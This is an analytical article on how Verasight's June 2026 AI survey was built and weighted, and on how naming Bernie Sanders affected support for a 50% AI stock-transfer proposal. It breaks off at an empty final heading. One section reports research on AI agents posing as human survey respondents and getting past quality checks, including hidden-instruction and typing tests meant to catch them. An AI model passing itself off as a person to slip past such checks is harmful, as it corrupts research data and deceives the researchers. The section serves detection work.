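# Verasight's June 2026 AI Survey: how it was built, and how its question on AI companies' stock was worded

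## The survey and the bill it asked about

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) is a 17-question online poll of 1,690 American adults. Verasight, a survey research company, collected the answers on June 18 and 19. Most questions cover the AI tools people use, their hopes and worries about the technology, and how far they want government to regulate it. One is about a proposal in the US Senate to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public.

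Verasight wrote that question in two forms and randomly assigned each respondent to one. (The count of 17 includes both forms, so nobody answered more than 16.) The unnamed version attributed the proposal to "a Senator"; 849 people saw this version, and support was 69%. The Sanders version named Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who had made the proposal; 841 people saw this version, and support was 64%.

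Both figures are high for a plan to put half of an industry under public ownership, but respondents were reacting to a single sentence about a 38-page bill.

### Some polling terms

Verasight drew its respondents from a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. The company says in *Better data starts with better recruitment* that its panel has more than 200,000 people. Members who had already answered surveys on other topics, such as shopping or elections, could have been invited to the AI survey by email.

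In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If a pollster draws 100 names at random from a list of all 10,000 voters in a town, each voter has a 1-in-100 chance. People who sign up through a link on a website don't form a probability sample, because nobody can work out how likely any given person was to come across the link. Verasight recruits both by random methods and by online advertising, and on its page about sampling it classifies the mixture as a "well-built nonprobability panel".

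Survey samples nearly always differ from the population, so pollsters weight them, counting some respondents more than others to make the sample match the population on chosen traits. Suppose women make up 51% of adults but 60% of the people who answer. Each woman then counts as 0.85 of a person (51 divided by 60) and each man as about 1.23 (49 divided by 40). Weighting corrects for the traits the pollster chose, but does much less for a trait nobody measured, such as how closely people follow politics.

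The margin of error is the range around an estimate that reflects chance in who ended up in the sample. Pollsters usually state it at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of n people who split evenly on a question, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). With 1,000 people, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 47% to 53%. Verasight gives a margin of 2.8 points for its full sample of 1,690, after allowing for weighting. The margin is wider for the stock question because each version went to only half the sample.

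A topline, such as the 69%, is the result for all respondents who got a question, before any breakdown by group. The 81% support among 18-to-29-year-olds who saw the same version comes from a breakdown by age.

The two versions of the stock question form a split-sample experiment, in which a pollster randomly assigns respondents to different wordings. Because the assignment is random, differences in answers larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the wording. If Verasight had instead shown everyone Sanders's name on Thursday and dropped it on Friday, a gap between the two days might only have reflected differences in who answered on each day.

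### Verasight, and who paid

Academic researchers founded Verasight, including Peter Enns, who teaches in Cornell University's Department of Government. Enns co-founded the company in 2020, according to a profile on The Org, and was executive director of the Roper Center for Public Opinion Research, a large archive of polls, from 2015 to 2022. The chief executive, Ben Leff, is also a co-founder, according to the title page of Leff's *Putting academic research to work* (2025).

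Verasight sells survey data. Its home page, *Real answers start with real people*, is aimed at academic researchers, investors, corporate teams and market research firms. In a March press release, Verasight (2026) called itself nonpartisan and said it supplies polling data to outlets including ABC News, the Associated Press, CBS News, CNN, Fox News Media and NBC News. It also runs a poll on US politics with the newsletter Strength In Numbers.

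It is less clear whether anyone else paid for the June survey. Neither the report, which carries the line "Prepared by Verasight", nor the company's article about the results, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), names a sponsor or client. The most likely explanation is that Verasight paid for the survey itself, as publicity. The article ends with a question about whether investors have priced in the risks of regulation and stock transfers, followed by an invitation to get in touch.

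This conflict of interest is weaker than it would have been if Sanders's allies or an AI company had commissioned the poll. A firm that advertises the quality of its data has good reason to get the numbers right, but also some reason to ask questions that will make news.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

According to the bill's opening findings, AI draws its value from books, computer code, conversations and other work that people have produced over generations, and the public should share in the proceeds. The bill would do this through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that holds assets such as shares. Alaska has had one, built on oil revenue, for 50 years, and in 2025 it paid each eligible resident $1,000.

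Under the U.S. Senate text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, AI companies would pay a tax in stock instead of cash. Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of all its shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so the stake of an investor who owned 10 million shares would fall from 10% to 5%. The cost would therefore fall on existing shareholders. Axios raised the objection, in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, that these include pension funds and the managers of ordinary Americans' retirement accounts.

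Sanders describes the measure as a one-time tax, for instance in his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But the bill also requires that whenever a taxed company later issues more stock, including stock it gives to employees as pay, it issue a matching amount to the fund so the public's share does not shrink.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The bill's broad definition of AI business includes large data centers, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of any model whose training took at least 10^25 computing operations. Axios interpreted this as covering Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to separate out their AI business,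 and the tax would apply only to that part.

This breadth explains how Sanders can estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, a figure that is in the press release but not in the bill. If half of the taxed businesses is worth $7 trillion, the whole must be worth about $14 trillion. The Associated Press put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion at the time, and *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) put OpenAI's at more than $850 billion. Half of those two companies would be worth roughly $0.9 trillion, so most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers, cloud computing providers and similar businesses. Survey respondents may not think of those businesses when they read "artificial intelligence companies".

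Sanders's other estimate is a yearly payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for some 340 million people. But the bill does not guarantee that amount. It authorizes Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, for direct payments and for purposes such as health care, education and housing. Paying everyone $1,000 would use nearly all of that money.

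The fund would not be allowed to make payouts that force it to sell its shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders said the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not currently profitable. Few technology companies, even profitable ones, pay out close to 5% of their market value a year.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would control the shares. The president would appoint its seven commissioners to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. Sanders's press release mentions a bipartisan list of names from Congress. Under the bill's text, the Senate majority leader submits the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House submits the lists for the other three. They must consult committee leaders from both parties on five of the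 seats, and no more than four commissioners may belong to the same party.

The commission would vote the fund's shares at every company and put as many representatives on each board of directors as those shares entitled it to. Their job would be to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the bill protects them from legal challenge when those goals conflict with the company's financial interests. Sanders seems to care about these powers at least as much as about the payments. He told reporters that voting shares would let the public prevent AI developments that would harm it. Verasight's question mentions the stock and the fund but leaves out the votes and the board seats, so a respondent could easily have thought the plan was purely financial.

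President Trump and OpenAI favored a milder idea, in which AI companies would voluntarily give small stakes to the federal government. Nolan cites industry estimates of 1% to 5% for these stakes. According to *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies but that he could not support a 50% stake.

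### From op-ed to write-up

Sanders first set out the plan on June 1, 2026, in a New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The op-ed already included the plan's main elements, which the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) summarized the same morning: a 50% public stake, a tax payable in stock, and a sovereign wealth fund to hold the shares. Roll Call notes that Sanders had not yet given a size threshold or explained how the government's shares would be governed.

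Those details came with the bill on Thursday, June 18, the day Verasight began its fieldwork. The bill, S. 4825 in the U.S. Senate's official record (2026), went to committee that day with no cosponsors. Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed no further action by August.

Respondents answered on the day the details came out or the day after. Some had presumably seen the news, but probably few knew about the commission or the rule on separating AI businesses, and the survey did not mention either. Everything in the question had been public since June 1, so Verasight could have written it without seeing the bill. The answers are therefore closer to a first response to the idea in the op-ed than to a judgment of the legislation.

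Verasight published its article on June 29, with the 69% in a heading and the 64% further down. The article gives the fieldwork dates as June 18 to 29. This is probably a mistake, since the full report gives June 18 and 19 throughout and June 29 was the publication date. By mid-July other outlets had reported the 69%, including The Next Web in *Most Americans now say the public should own half*.

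## How respondents were recruited, checked and weighted

Verasight recruited all respondents to the June survey by emailing members of its existing panel. Members had joined the panel in one of three ways.

### Recruitment

In address-based sampling, a pollster draws home addresses at random from a list and invites the people who live there. The usual list in the United States is the Postal Service's delivery file, which covers 98% to 99% of the population, according to SSRS (2025), a survey firm that recruits most of its own panel this way. In a May article about its checks, Verasight (2026) says it confirms that a person who joins this way is the one it selected.

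Random person-to-person texting applies the same idea to phone numbers. The phrase usually means that a person sends each message, rather than a machine sending them in bulk. Verasight does not describe the list the phone numbers come from.

"Dynamic online targeting" is Verasight's term for recruiting people online, mainly through ads. "Dynamic" presumably means that Verasight aims its ads at the kinds of people the panel lacks. Because it recruits this way, the panel as a whole is not a probability sample.

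How far the sample falls short of a probability panel depends on the mix of recruitment sources, which Verasight does not publish. The sample would be close to a probability panel if nine in ten respondents came from letters and texts, but close to an ordinary opt-in panel, which people join by volunteering, if nine in ten came from ads. Buyers of survey data routinely ask about the mix, and the industry's standard list of questions for panel companies, which SSRS answers in the same document, includes one about each source's percentage share.

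### Checks on respondents

To join, a person must reply to a text message using a mobile phone registered with a major US carrier. Verasight rejects internet phone numbers, which are cheap to create in bulk. It compares members' details with voter files where it can, and Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) mentions other public records, such as records of car ownership.

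Verasight asks for government ID only when something looks wrong, such as when several accounts seem to share a device. Fewer than 1% of respondents are asked. Verasight argues against asking everyone, saying that roughly 10% of US adults have no current driver's license and that these adults are more often young, poor, Black, Hispanic or disabled. Checking everyone's ID would probably stop more impostors but also lose people whom a national sample needs.

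Members earn points for taking surveys and can exchange them for Venmo or PayPal payments, gift cards or donations to charity. Verasight pays members for every survey it invites them to. On some platforms, people who give the "wrong" answer to a screening question earn nothing, so they learn to claim whatever traits they think will qualify them. The June survey was open to any adult US resident, so there was little to lie about in order to qualify. Payment still gives people a reason to rush, and several of the remaining checks address this.

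During the survey, Google's reCAPTCHA v3 software scores how human a visitor's behavior looks, without setting a puzzle. Attention checks are questions with an obvious right answer, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. Straight-lining means choosing the same answer for every item in a list. The June survey's list of nine statements about AI was well suited to catching this, because some statements were favorable and others hostile, so anyone who strongly agreed with all nine would be contradicting themselves. The stock question was a single item with four answers, so a careless answer to it would look the same as a considered one.

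Afterwards Verasight removed duplicates, people who had failed the attention or straight-lining checks, and anyone who took less than 30% of the median time. That time cutoff is lenient. The questionnaire called for up to 54 answers, counting each item in a list separately. If the median were eight minutes (Verasight does not report it), a respondent who gave all 54 could have averaged under three seconds per answer and stayed in the data.

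Verasight (2026) says it confirmed that all responses to its March survey of 5,000 adults came from US internet addresses. The June statement is otherwise almost word for word the same, but doesn't mention this check. Verasight may have run the check in June without reporting it.

Together, these steps are fairly good grounds for calling a respondent "verified", meaning a real person who answered once. They do much less to make the sample representative, as Verasight acknowledges in the May article. For example, if all 1,690 respondents had joined after seeing an ad in a stock-trading app, they could all pass every check and still have unusual views on who should own AI companies.

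### Fieldwork on June 18 and 19

The "June 18 - 29" in Verasight's article about the results is almost certainly a typo for June 18 to 19. The article came out on June 29, so interviews that lasted until then would have left no time for weighting and writing. The longer period would not be unusual in itself, since Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* explains that most of the company's multi-topic surveys run for about two weeks.

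The two days were a Thursday and a Friday, which was the Juneteenth holiday. A short window favors people who open their email promptly. They may also follow the news more closely, and Verasight did not weight on that trait.

### Weighting

Verasight weighted the sample on nine traits. It matched age, race and ethnicity, sex, income, education, region and metropolitan status to the May 2026 Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey that produces the official unemployment rate. It matched party identification to a three-year running average from the National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS), which Pew Research Center runs every year as a benchmark for other pollsters. It also matched the sample to the 2024 presidential vote.

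The two political targets matter most for the stock question, because opinion on it differed by party. In the unnamed version, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the proposal. A sample with too few Republicans would have overstated support.

To illustrate the correction with invented numbers for the sample, suppose 1,000 people answer and 300 of them are Republicans, when the target is 450. Suppose also that 59% of the Republicans and 80% of everyone else support the proposal.

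- Without weights, support is 0.30 × 59 + 0.70 × 80 = 73.7%.
- To reach the target, each Republican counts as 450/300 = 1.5 people and everyone else as 550/700 = 0.79.
- With weights, support is 0.45 × 59 + 0.55 × 80 = 70.6%.

So a serious shortage of Republicans in the sample would have added about three points, and weighting would have removed them. Pollsters who weight on many traits usually adjust the sample to match the population on one trait at a time, repeating the cycle until it matches on all of them.

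Averaging three years of party figures smooths out chance variation, but the target lags if party identification has changed. If fewer people called themselves Republicans in mid-2026 than the average implies, Verasight gave Republicans slightly too much weight and slightly understated support.

The published party figures imply a total a couple of points higher than the reported 69%, a gap too small to change the overall finding. If Democrats and Republicans were equally numerous, groups at 82%, 77% and 59% would average at least 70%, and at least 71% with a realistic share of independents. Respondents outside the three groups may have been less supportive. The half of the sample that saw this version may also have contained a larger share of Republicans than the whole did, since Verasight describes weighting only the full sample.

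### The margin of error

Weighting has a cost. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, and chance has more room to move it. The design effect measures this cost. For a sample of n people with weights w, a common approximation is

design effect = n × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)².

In the example above, the 300 Republicans contribute 300 × 1.5² = 675 to the sum of the squared weights and the other 700 people contribute about 432, for a total of about 1,107. The weights add up to 1,000, so the design effect is 1,000 × 1,107 / 1,000², or about 1.11. The 1,000 interviews carry as much information as a simple random sample of about 900.

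Verasight does not publish its design effect, but it can be calculated from the reported margin of error, which is 2.8 points. A simple random sample of 1,690 would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25/1,690), or 2.384 points. The design effect multiplies the variance, and the margin grows with the square root of the variance, so the design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins, or (2.8/2.384)² = 1.38. Dividing 1,690 by 1.38 gives an effective sample of about 1,225. Because the 2.8 is rounded, the true design effect could be anywhere from 1.33 to 1.43.

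This design effect is ordinary. *How our surveys work*, from The Argument, a magazine that hires Verasight to collect its polling data, reports design effects of 1.2 for the magazine's first survey and 1.36 for an April 2025 New York Times poll, and suggests staying below 2.0 as a rule of thumb. Verasight's own March survey had five groups of 1,000 respondents with margins of 3.4 to 3.6 points, which by the same arithmetic implies design effects of about 1.2 to 1.35. The June sample seems to have needed slightly more correction, perhaps because of the two-day window, though rounding could account for much of the difference. With the same design effect, the margin for each version of the stock question is about 4 points.

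All of this assumes that the weighted respondents are as good as a random sample. The formula measures only the error due to chance in who is sampled. If people who click on survey ads are more hostile to large companies than other people of the same age, income and party, every sample from the panel will overstate that hostility, and interviewing more panelists won't correct it.

Guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2016), the main US professional body for pollsters, lists the formula among four common ways of stating precision for nonprobability samples. But under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), pollsters may give a margin of error for such a sample only if they describe in detail the underlying model and how they validated its assumptions. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* already contained the same rule in 2021. Verasight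 names its formula and mentions the design effect, but it does not state the assumption or report any test of it, which seems to fall short of the rule.

### Undisclosed details

The AAPOR code also requires pollsters to state plainly whether a sample is probability, nonprobability or a combination, and to give the number of interviews from each source. The June report calls the sample "nationally representative" and lists the three recruitment routes, but it doesn't state the sample type or give those numbers. Verasight could reply that it drew the sample from one source, its own panel, but a reader still can't tell how much of the result depends on volunteers.

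Several other numbers would help in judging the survey:

- how many members Verasight invited, and what share of them responded
- how many respondents each quality check removed
- what the sample looked like before weighting, and how large the largest weights were

Under the code, pollsters can withhold participation figures until someone asks for them, and then have 30 days to provide them. The share of respondents removed for answering too quickly matters because people who rush are unlikely to be a cross-section of the public. Removing 2% would be routine, but removing 25% would reshape the sample.

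Verasight notes at the end of its report that it belongs to AAPOR's Transparency Initiative. Membership signals a willingness to disclose methods, but AAPOR says on its *Transparency Initiative* page that it makes no judgment about their quality.

### How accurate samples like this are

The best way to test a sample is to ask it questions with known answers. Mercer and Lau did this for Pew in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023). In summer 2021 they gave the same questionnaire to about 5,000 people from each of three probability panels and three opt-in samples. They weighted all six samples the same way and compared the answers with government data on 28 subjects, such as voting, health and employment. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

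The gap was much wider among 18-to-29-year-olds, with an average error of 11.2 points in the opt-in samples and 3.6 in the probability panels. Support in this age group was 81% in Verasight's unnamed version.

Mercer and Lau traced much of the error to "bogus respondents", who say yes to almost anything to finish. In the opt-in samples, 8% of all adults and 15% of those under 30 answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% or 2% in the probability panels. Such respondents would probably also click "support" on a stock transfer. If 8% of Verasight's respondents had done so regardless of the question, support among the rest would be (69 − 8)/92, or about 66%. If 15% of young respondents had, support among the rest of that group would be 78% instead of 81%.

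The survey's other answers suggest that the problem was smaller than this. If careless agreement were inflating the figures for young adults, they should have agreed more than older people with every proposal. But they were less supportive than people aged 65 and over of all three regulations in the survey. For example, 83% of young adults supported making AI companies publish safety test results, compared with 96% of the oldest group. Young adults' enthusiasm for the stock transfer looks specific to that proposal.

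It is also unclear how far Pew's figures apply to Verasight, which mixes random and opt-in recruitment. The Collaborative Midterm Survey provides closer evidence on mixtures, because it interviewed 19,820 people around the 2022 elections using several random and nonrandom methods at once. *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey* (Enns, Barry and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the results. Its lead author is Verasight's co-founder, though the paper does not list Verasight among the sample providers.

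Republicans won 51.4% of the two-party vote for the House. The estimate was 51.2% from the probability samples and 48.8% from the nonprobability samples. Enns and colleagues also checked estimates of the number of births since 2012 against birth records, and there the nonprobability samples were somewhat closer. They also built thousands of artificial samples of 1,000 people, mixing the two types in different proportions. For the House vote, samples with a larger probability share were slightly more accurate, but going from no probability sample to 100% changed the estimate by only about two points. For births, the best mixture was roughly 30% probability and 70% nonprobability.

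Low response rates are part of the probability samples' difficulty. In that survey, the rates for the random methods ranged from 0.8% to 6%. A pollster who draws names at random and hears back from 2% of them also has to assume that the other 98% would have answered much like the respondents, once the respondents are properly weighted. This makes the two kinds of sample less different in theory, though Pew's results suggest that some difference remains.

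Verasight (2026) also compared more than 7,000 responses from registered voters with the 2025 election results in California, New Jersey, Virginia and New York City. On another page, Verasight says its data came within 1.5% of the results. That is a good record, but Verasight made the comparison itself, and elections are where opt-in samples do best. Mercer and Lau name recent election polls as an exception to the general advantage of probability samples. There is no official count of opinion on a 50% stock transfer to check the survey against. Given these studies, it would be sensible to allow for a few points of error in the 69%, in either direction, beyond the stated margin.

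### AI agents among the respondents

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent, a program that can operate a website without human help, could complete online surveys and pass the usual quality checks. The danger seems greatest for opt-in panels, which people volunteer to join. *Public opinion trends in American society* points out that a program can sign up for such a panel more easily than it can take the place of a person whom researchers have picked in advance.

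Verasight (2026) responds that two independent studies found "near zero evidence of AI agents" in its data. That fairly describes one of them, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, for which Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the survey company Prolific, and six co-authors recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Their software flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The quality of human answers varied much more across platforms, and was higher at companies that run their own panels than at marketplaces.

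Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's software correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. It also reports that Prolific paid for the study and employs two of its authors. Westwood, who declined to join the project, objected that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific has not released the software.

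Verasight does not name the other study, but it is almost certainly *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), published in October after an earlier preprint. Verasight quotes a political scientist, Brendan Nyhan, who singled out Prolific, Verasight and CloudResearch Connect for their low rates, and those three platforms have the lowest rates in that paper.

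Zhang and colleagues first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents. They kept the five tests that people nearly always passed and agents often failed. One checked for unnaturally fast or even typing, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The failure rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

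Verasight's summary calls these results "equivalent" to the Prolific study's, which is too generous. The difference between 8.6% and 2.4% is statistically significant, although the difference from Prolific is not. But 8.6% of Verasight's 105 respondents is nine people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. A failed test also doesn't prove that an agent was answering, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a person who looked up an answer or pasted in text could fail too.

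*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) estimates that agents working alone make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms, and treats people who consult a chatbot as the likelier threat. That sort of help would probably have done little damage to the June survey, which asked for opinions and offered a list of answers to click, because few people would bother to ask a chatbot whether they support something. But a survey without typed answers can't use the typing test, which was the best of the five in Zhang's study. reCAPTCHA, the tool that Verasight names, was the least effective.

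Cost gives some protection. One expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that Zhang's team never caught, but running it cost $6.23 for each $1 it earned. On Verasight's panel, an agent would also need a carrier-registered phone and a consistent identity over many weeks, and it could take only a limited number of surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that nobody has shown an agent lasting long in a managed panel. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

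These economics could change quickly as agents get cheaper. Jonathan Robinson of CloudResearch, which sells survey samples, wrote that the company had not yet seen such agents in real use. A few months later, Robinson reported in *The Bots Have Arrived* that it had caught fully autonomous agents attempting its surveys.

A majority of the humans would still favor the stock transfer even if 8.6% of the respondents who saw the unnamed version were really agents. Support among the humans would be about 66% if all the agents had chosen "support", and about 75% if they had all chosen "oppose".

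## The exact question, its two versions and the answers

The stock question had two sentences. In the version that didn't name the senator, the first sentence began "Recently, a Senator proposed legislation that would require artificial intelligence companies" and ended "to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The second was "Do you support or oppose this proposal?" For the Sanders version, Verasight replaced "a Senator" with "Senator Bernie Sanders" and changed nothing else.

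Both versions had the same four answer choices: strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose and strongly oppose. Neither had a not-sure option, so everyone who answered had to choose either support or opposition.

Because only the sponsor differs between the two versions, the experiment measures the effect of Sanders's name on the answers. It can't show whether the 50% figure, the word "require" or the description of the fund raised or lowered support, because both groups read those words. If any of that wording added ten points, it probably added about ten to each version and left the gap between the versions unchanged.

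Respondents who saw the unnamed version still read that a senator had proposed legislation, so they learned that an elected official takes the idea seriously. Verasight could have tested a third wording, such as "some people have suggested", but splitting the sample three ways would have left only about 560 people in each group.

The Sanders version doesn't mention a party, so the name could affect only respondents who already had some idea who Sanders is, which is probably most of them. In July, YouGov (2026) asked Americans which of eight politicians associated with the Democratic Party were socialists, and 55% picked Sanders, more than picked any of the others. So respondents may have inferred from the name that the policy comes from the left, and they may also have reacted to whether they like Sanders. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

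### Results for all respondents

| Answer | Unnamed version (849 people) | Sanders version (841 people) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% | +3 |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% | −8 |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% | +1 |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| **Total support** | **69%** | **64%** | **−5** |

Pooling the two versions gives (849 × 69 + 841 × 64) / 1,690, or about 66.5%. This averages the results of two different questions, so it isn't strictly the answer to either. But it uses all 1,690 respondents and is a reasonable figure for anyone who wants a single number without choosing the more favorable version.

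Of the 69% who supported the unnamed proposal, most did so mildly, with 48% of all respondents somewhat supporting it and 21% strongly supporting it. The same respondents felt more strongly about AI regulation. About 55% strongly supported making companies publish safety test results, and about 45% strongly supported letting the government block a risky AI system. These two figures are averages across Verasight's age groups, weighted by each group's approximate share of the adult population.

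The wording of the answers doesn't explain that contrast. The milder favorable answer was "support" in the regulation questions and "somewhat support" in the stock question. Someone with a fairly firm opinion might accept "support" but find "somewhat support" too weak and choose "strongly" instead. If anything, this should have produced more strong answers to the stock question, but there were far fewer.

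The figures for the unnamed version add up to 101% because of rounding. Before rounding, the two opposing answers, published as 20% and 12%, must have been at least 19.5% and 11.5%, which leaves at most 69% for support. The two supporting answers must have been at least 20.5% and 47.5%, so support was at least 68%. By the same reasoning, support in the Sanders version was between 63% and 65%. The unrounded gap between the versions is therefore more likely to be slightly under 5 points than slightly over.

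### Could the gap be chance?

Verasight doesn't publish a margin of error for either version or a test of the difference between them. The statistics below are calculated from its published percentages, using the design effect of 1.38 implied by the survey's overall margin of error.

Support was 69% plus or minus 3.7 points in one version and 64% plus or minus 3.8 points in the other, so the margins at these support levels are slightly smaller than the roughly 4 points for each version. The two ranges overlap, but deciding whether the versions differ requires combining both errors into a single interval for the gap.

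The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. For a percentage p from n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), and weighting multiplies it by the square root of the design effect.

- For the unnamed version, √(0.69 × 0.31/849) × √1.38 = 1.86 points.
- For the Sanders version, √(0.64 × 0.36/841) × √1.38 = 1.94 points.
- For the difference between them, √(1.86² + 1.94²) = 2.69 points.

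Multiplying 2.69 by 1.96 gives 5.3, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points. A negative value would mean that Sanders's name raised support. The interval just includes zero, so the gap narrowly misses conventional statistical significance. If the name had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of 5 points or more in either direction about 6% of the time, compared with the usual cutoff of 5%.

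Whether the result is statistically significant depends on small choices in the calculation. Ignoring the weighting gives an interval of 0.5 to 9.5 points, which would make the gap significant. Starting from a gap of 4.5 points, which is plausible given the rounding, raises the probability from 6% to about 10%. It makes more sense to treat the result as moderate evidence that Sanders's name lowered support, by an amount that could be close to zero or close to ten points.

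The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. For a true gap of 69% against 64%, the number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.69 × 0.31 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 0.05² × 1.38,

or about 1,900. That would have meant 3,800 people for the two versions, more than twice Verasight's sample. With about 845 in each group, the power was only about 46%. Even if the name really does cost 5 points of support, a survey of this size would miss the effect slightly more often than it found it.

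The fall in "somewhat support", from 48% to 40%, looks clearer. Its interval runs from 2.5 to 13.5 points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 0.5% of the time. But it is the largest of four differences, and comparing four answers gives chance more opportunities to produce a large one. Multiplying the probability by four, a standard correction for this, gives about 2%. A chi-squared test, which compares all four answers at once, gives almost exactly 5%. The evidence that the name changed the pattern of answers is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

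The share answering "strongly support" moved in the opposite direction. Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* reported that it was 3 points higher with Sanders's name attached. The interval for that difference runs from −1.7 to 7.7 points, so it could easily be chance. If the increase is real, the name made some supporters more enthusiastic while putting off people with weaker opinions.

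Scoring the answers from 1 for "strongly oppose" to 4 for "strongly support" gives an average of 2.77 for the unnamed version and 2.73 for the Sanders version. The averages are close because the Sanders version's extra strong supporters nearly offset its extra opponents. By this measure, naming Sanders appears to have hardly mattered, although total support alone would suggest that it hurt the proposal.

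### Results by age

The table below gives total support by age, along with the share who chose either of the two "strongly" answers, for or against.

| Age | Support, unnamed | Support, Sanders | Strong answers, unnamed | Strong answers, Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 81% | 69% | 27% | 28% |
| 30–49 | 69% | 69% | 35% | 41% |
| 50–64 | 66% | 61% | 32% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 62% | 57% | 33% | 44% |

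In the version that didn't name Sanders, support fell with age, from 81% among people under 30 to 62% among those 65 and over. Support was lowest among people 65 and over who read the version naming him, but 57% of them were still in favor.

The 12-point drop among young adults doesn't show that they react worse to Sanders than older people do. Such a reaction would be surprising, since his strongest support in the 2016 and 2020 presidential primaries came from young voters. If about a fifth of respondents were under 30, roughly 170 young adults saw each version, and the interval for their drop runs from about 1 to 23 points. Everyone else dropped by about 3 points, and with groups this small, chance could easily produce the difference between the two drops.

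The 81% support among young adults comes from the version of the question that didn't name Sanders. Verasight's article gives that figure shortly after discussing the version that named him, so a reader could assume it applies to that version. When the question named Sanders, the proposal had 69% support among both young adults and 30-to-49-year-olds.

Naming Sanders seems to have made older people more likely to hold strong opinions on both sides. Among those 65 and over, strong support rose from 16% to 21% and strong opposition from 17% to 23%. Among those aged 50 to 64, both strong answers rose by 4 points. For the two groups combined, strong answers rose by between 9 and 10 points, which is more than chance would usually explain, though this pattern was also found only by looking through the data. A possible explanation is that older Americans have had longer to form an opinion of Sanders,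 and may have relied on it when answering an unfamiliar question about stock.

### Results by party

Naming Sanders reduced Republican support from 59% to 48%, a roughly even split. In the unnamed version, support was 82% among Democrats and 77% among independents. Verasight gives no figures for either group in the Sanders version.

That 11-point drop is enough to explain nearly all of the overall decline. If 40% of respondents were Republicans, their drop would lower total support by 0.40 × 11, or 4.4 points. The remaining 0.6 of a point would correspond to a fall of about 1 point in everyone else's support.

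On the same assumption, about 340 Republicans saw each version, and the interval for their drop runs from about 2 to 20 points, which excludes zero. This comparison is also more trustworthy than the one for "somewhat support", because anyone familiar with American politics would have predicted before seeing the data that Sanders's name would put Republicans off.

The party figures for the unnamed version don't quite match the 69% total, since they average at least 71% under a realistic party split. If independents were 20% of the sample, an average of 69% would require 52% Republicans and only 28% Democrats, but party identification in the United States is much closer to even. An unlucky random split can't explain the mismatch either. In a sample this size, the Republican share in one half would rarely differ from the share in the whole by more than about 3 points, which would change total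 support by less than a point.

Respondents who belong to none of the three groups are a better explanation for the difference. With a sample of 40% Democrats, 40% Republicans, 10% independents and 10% others, for example, total support would be 69% if about 49% of the others supported the proposal. Verasight doesn't give the party shares or explain the difference.

The age figures do match the totals. About a fifth of American adults are under 30, a third are 30 to 49, and a little under a quarter are in each of the two older groups. Weighted by those shares, the four age results average 69% for the unnamed version and 64% for the Sanders version. So the totals are probably right, and the uncertainty is in how Verasight divided people by party. The party percentages may be a few points off for Democrats, independents and Republicans in general, but not by enough to erase the gap between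 the parties.

### What research says about named sponsors

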